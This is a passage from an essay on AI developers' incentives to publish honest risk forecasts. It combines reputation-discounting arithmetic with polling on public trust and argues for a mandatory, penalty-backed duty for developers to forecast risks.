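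A simple calculation shows when cashing in pays. Suppose being believed is worth 1 to a developer each year, and it values each year at 0.9 of the one before. The future benefit is

0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + ... = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9.

If outsiders will certainly expose a lie within the year and never trust the developer again, the developer should tell the truth unless the lie is worth more than 9. Later exposure weakens the incentive to be truthful surprisingly little, since the developer still loses about 6.6 if the lie is exposed three years later.

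The deterrent fails when exposure is unlikely. If only an event with a probability of 1% would reveal the lie, the expected loss is 0.01 × 9 = 0.09, so a lie worth a tenth of one year's credibility would be profitable. The threshold is the same for a developer that lies every year until the event happens, because it collects the gain each time it takes the risk.

Managers may care less about the future than their company does. An executive who expects to leave in two years would lose only 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. The table gives the largest lie that a reputation can deter in each case.

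| Chance that a lie comes out within the year | Company that expects to last | Executive who leaves in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, because an outsider repeats every test | 9 | 1.71 |
| 20%, because auditors catch one lie in five | 1.8 | 0.34 |
| 1%, because only a rare event would reveal it | 0.09 | 0.02 |

If being believed is worth $100 million a year, the reputation is worth $900 million. But a developer might earn $2 billion by releasing a model that an honest forecast would delay, and it would then lie even if outsiders were certain to find out. If only the 1% event could expose the lie, a gain of just over $9 million would be enough for the developer to lie.

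These figures overstate the developer's incentive to be honest, because a catastrophe doesn't prove that anyone lied. Suppose a developer announces a 0.3% risk of an epidemic, and outsiders think there is a 10% chance that it privately believes the risk is 1.5%. After one epidemic, they should raise that 10% to 36%, so they would still think the developer had more likely been honest and unlucky. And if the disaster destroyed the company, it would do so whether or not the developer had been honest, so concern for its reputation would give it no reason to avoid lying.

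A good record on questions where a developer loses little by being honest doesn't solve this problem, but an admission that harms the developer is informative. If half of all developers are always honest, and the other half would make such an admission only one time in five, then making one raises the chance that a developer is always honest from 50% to 83%.

A strong reputation can even make concealment easier. Kellogg Insight, a magazine from Northwestern University's business school, describes a model in which managers can use a reputation for openness to delay disclosing bad news. Dye, who had earlier shown how managers hide behind others who have nothing to report, cites Bernie Madoff as an extreme example. Madoff's excellent reputation among investors made his fraud easier to run and allowed it to grow. Trust reduced the scrutiny he faced, as the model suggests, although he was a criminal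 rather than a forecaster with a conflict of interest.

### How people reacted to developers' warnings

In 2026 Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model with strong cyber abilities, because it considered the model too powerful for wider release. OpenAI's Sam Altman called this "fear-based marketing". OpenAI then released its own security tool and also restricted access to it, according to Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping*.

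Both explanations can be true, since giving up sales makes a warning more believable and also advertises the product. OpenAI did the same, which suggests that it saw either a real danger or a good sales technique. A published forecast would have helped people decide between the two explanations, because they could have checked later whether the harm Anthropic feared was as likely as it had claimed.

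Fast Company argues that constant warnings are bad for the industry's brand. It points to a March 2026 poll in which 57% of respondents said the risks of AI outweighed the benefits. The poll doesn't show that warnings caused this opinion, and the article lists other reasons for AI's unpopularity, including job losses, cheating and energy use. It also mentions surveys in which opinions of AI worsened while its use rose. If people keep buying products from companies they distrust, customers' trust may be worth less to a developer than it hopes.

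Most Americans seem to believe the warnings. In a September Politico poll, most people accepted AI leaders' claims that the technology could destroy humanity (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). In October, 64% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

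People can believe in the danger without trusting the company that describes it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69% had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and stronger safety standards, and 73% worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. Many doubted that the companies could regulate themselves, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. These answers don't show whether respondents thought the companies were sincere or were exaggerating to sell their products.

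The same poll found that 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. People may have been worried already, so this doesn't show that the companies' appeals persuaded anyone. The share who thought AI was harming society rose from 36% in August to 39%, but a change that small could be sampling error.

Public support also didn't quickly lead to policy. The Straits Times noted that the calls for federal action had achieved little and that President Trump favoured fast development. The White House accord later that month was voluntary. A developer that wants a slowdown may therefore not get one even if it convinces most of the public.

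Investors' reactions to risk forecasts are harder to study than their reactions to profit forecasts. Ng and colleagues could track share prices for three days after each of thousands of dated, numerical forecasts. An unlisted developer has no daily share price, and the share prices of Google and Meta depend heavily on advertising. Developers' sales have grown during years of warnings, but their models have also improved, so the growth doesn't show that candour attracts customers or that it does no harm.

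### When self-interest is enough

A developer's own interests should keep it fairly honest when outsiders can soon check its forecasts and little money is at stake. Suppose it could gain $50 million by exaggerating a forecast of its next model's benchmark score, but would lose a reputation worth $900 million if caught. It would tell the truth if the chance of exposure was above 5.6%, so an independent tester who checked a random tenth of such forecasts would be enough. The company could publish these forecasts voluntarily, and a safe developer with good forecasters might profit from doing so.

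The company could also partly commit itself to publishing forecasts. Miller recommends that managers publish a written policy on when and how they will forecast, and explain afterwards why results differed. If a developer set a fixed date every six months, people would notice a missing forecast. But the company could withdraw its own policy, most likely when the news turned bad.

Some of a forecast's effects fall on other developers, which also weakens the incentive to make one. Miller describes several studies in which one company's profit forecast moved the share prices of others in its industry, though by much less than its own. A credible warning from one AI developer would similarly make people worry about its competitors' models. The developer would do the work and take the legal risk, while everyone else could learn from the forecast without either. In the research, however, companies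 that issued their own forecasts suffered less when a competitor announced news. A developer with a trusted forecast might likewise lose less business after another developer's accident.

For catastrophes, neither effect is nearly large enough to make a reputation worth as much as a lie. Developers therefore need a common duty to forecast the same risks on the same dates, with outsiders able to inspect the evidence. Otherwise developers with good news will volunteer forecasts and the rest will find reasons to wait. The duty would also need heavy penalties. In the earlier example of a $2 billion pause, a developer would have to stand to lose $10 billion to be deterred from concealment. Its reputation would supply $0.9 billion of that, and the law would have to supply the other $9.1 billion.
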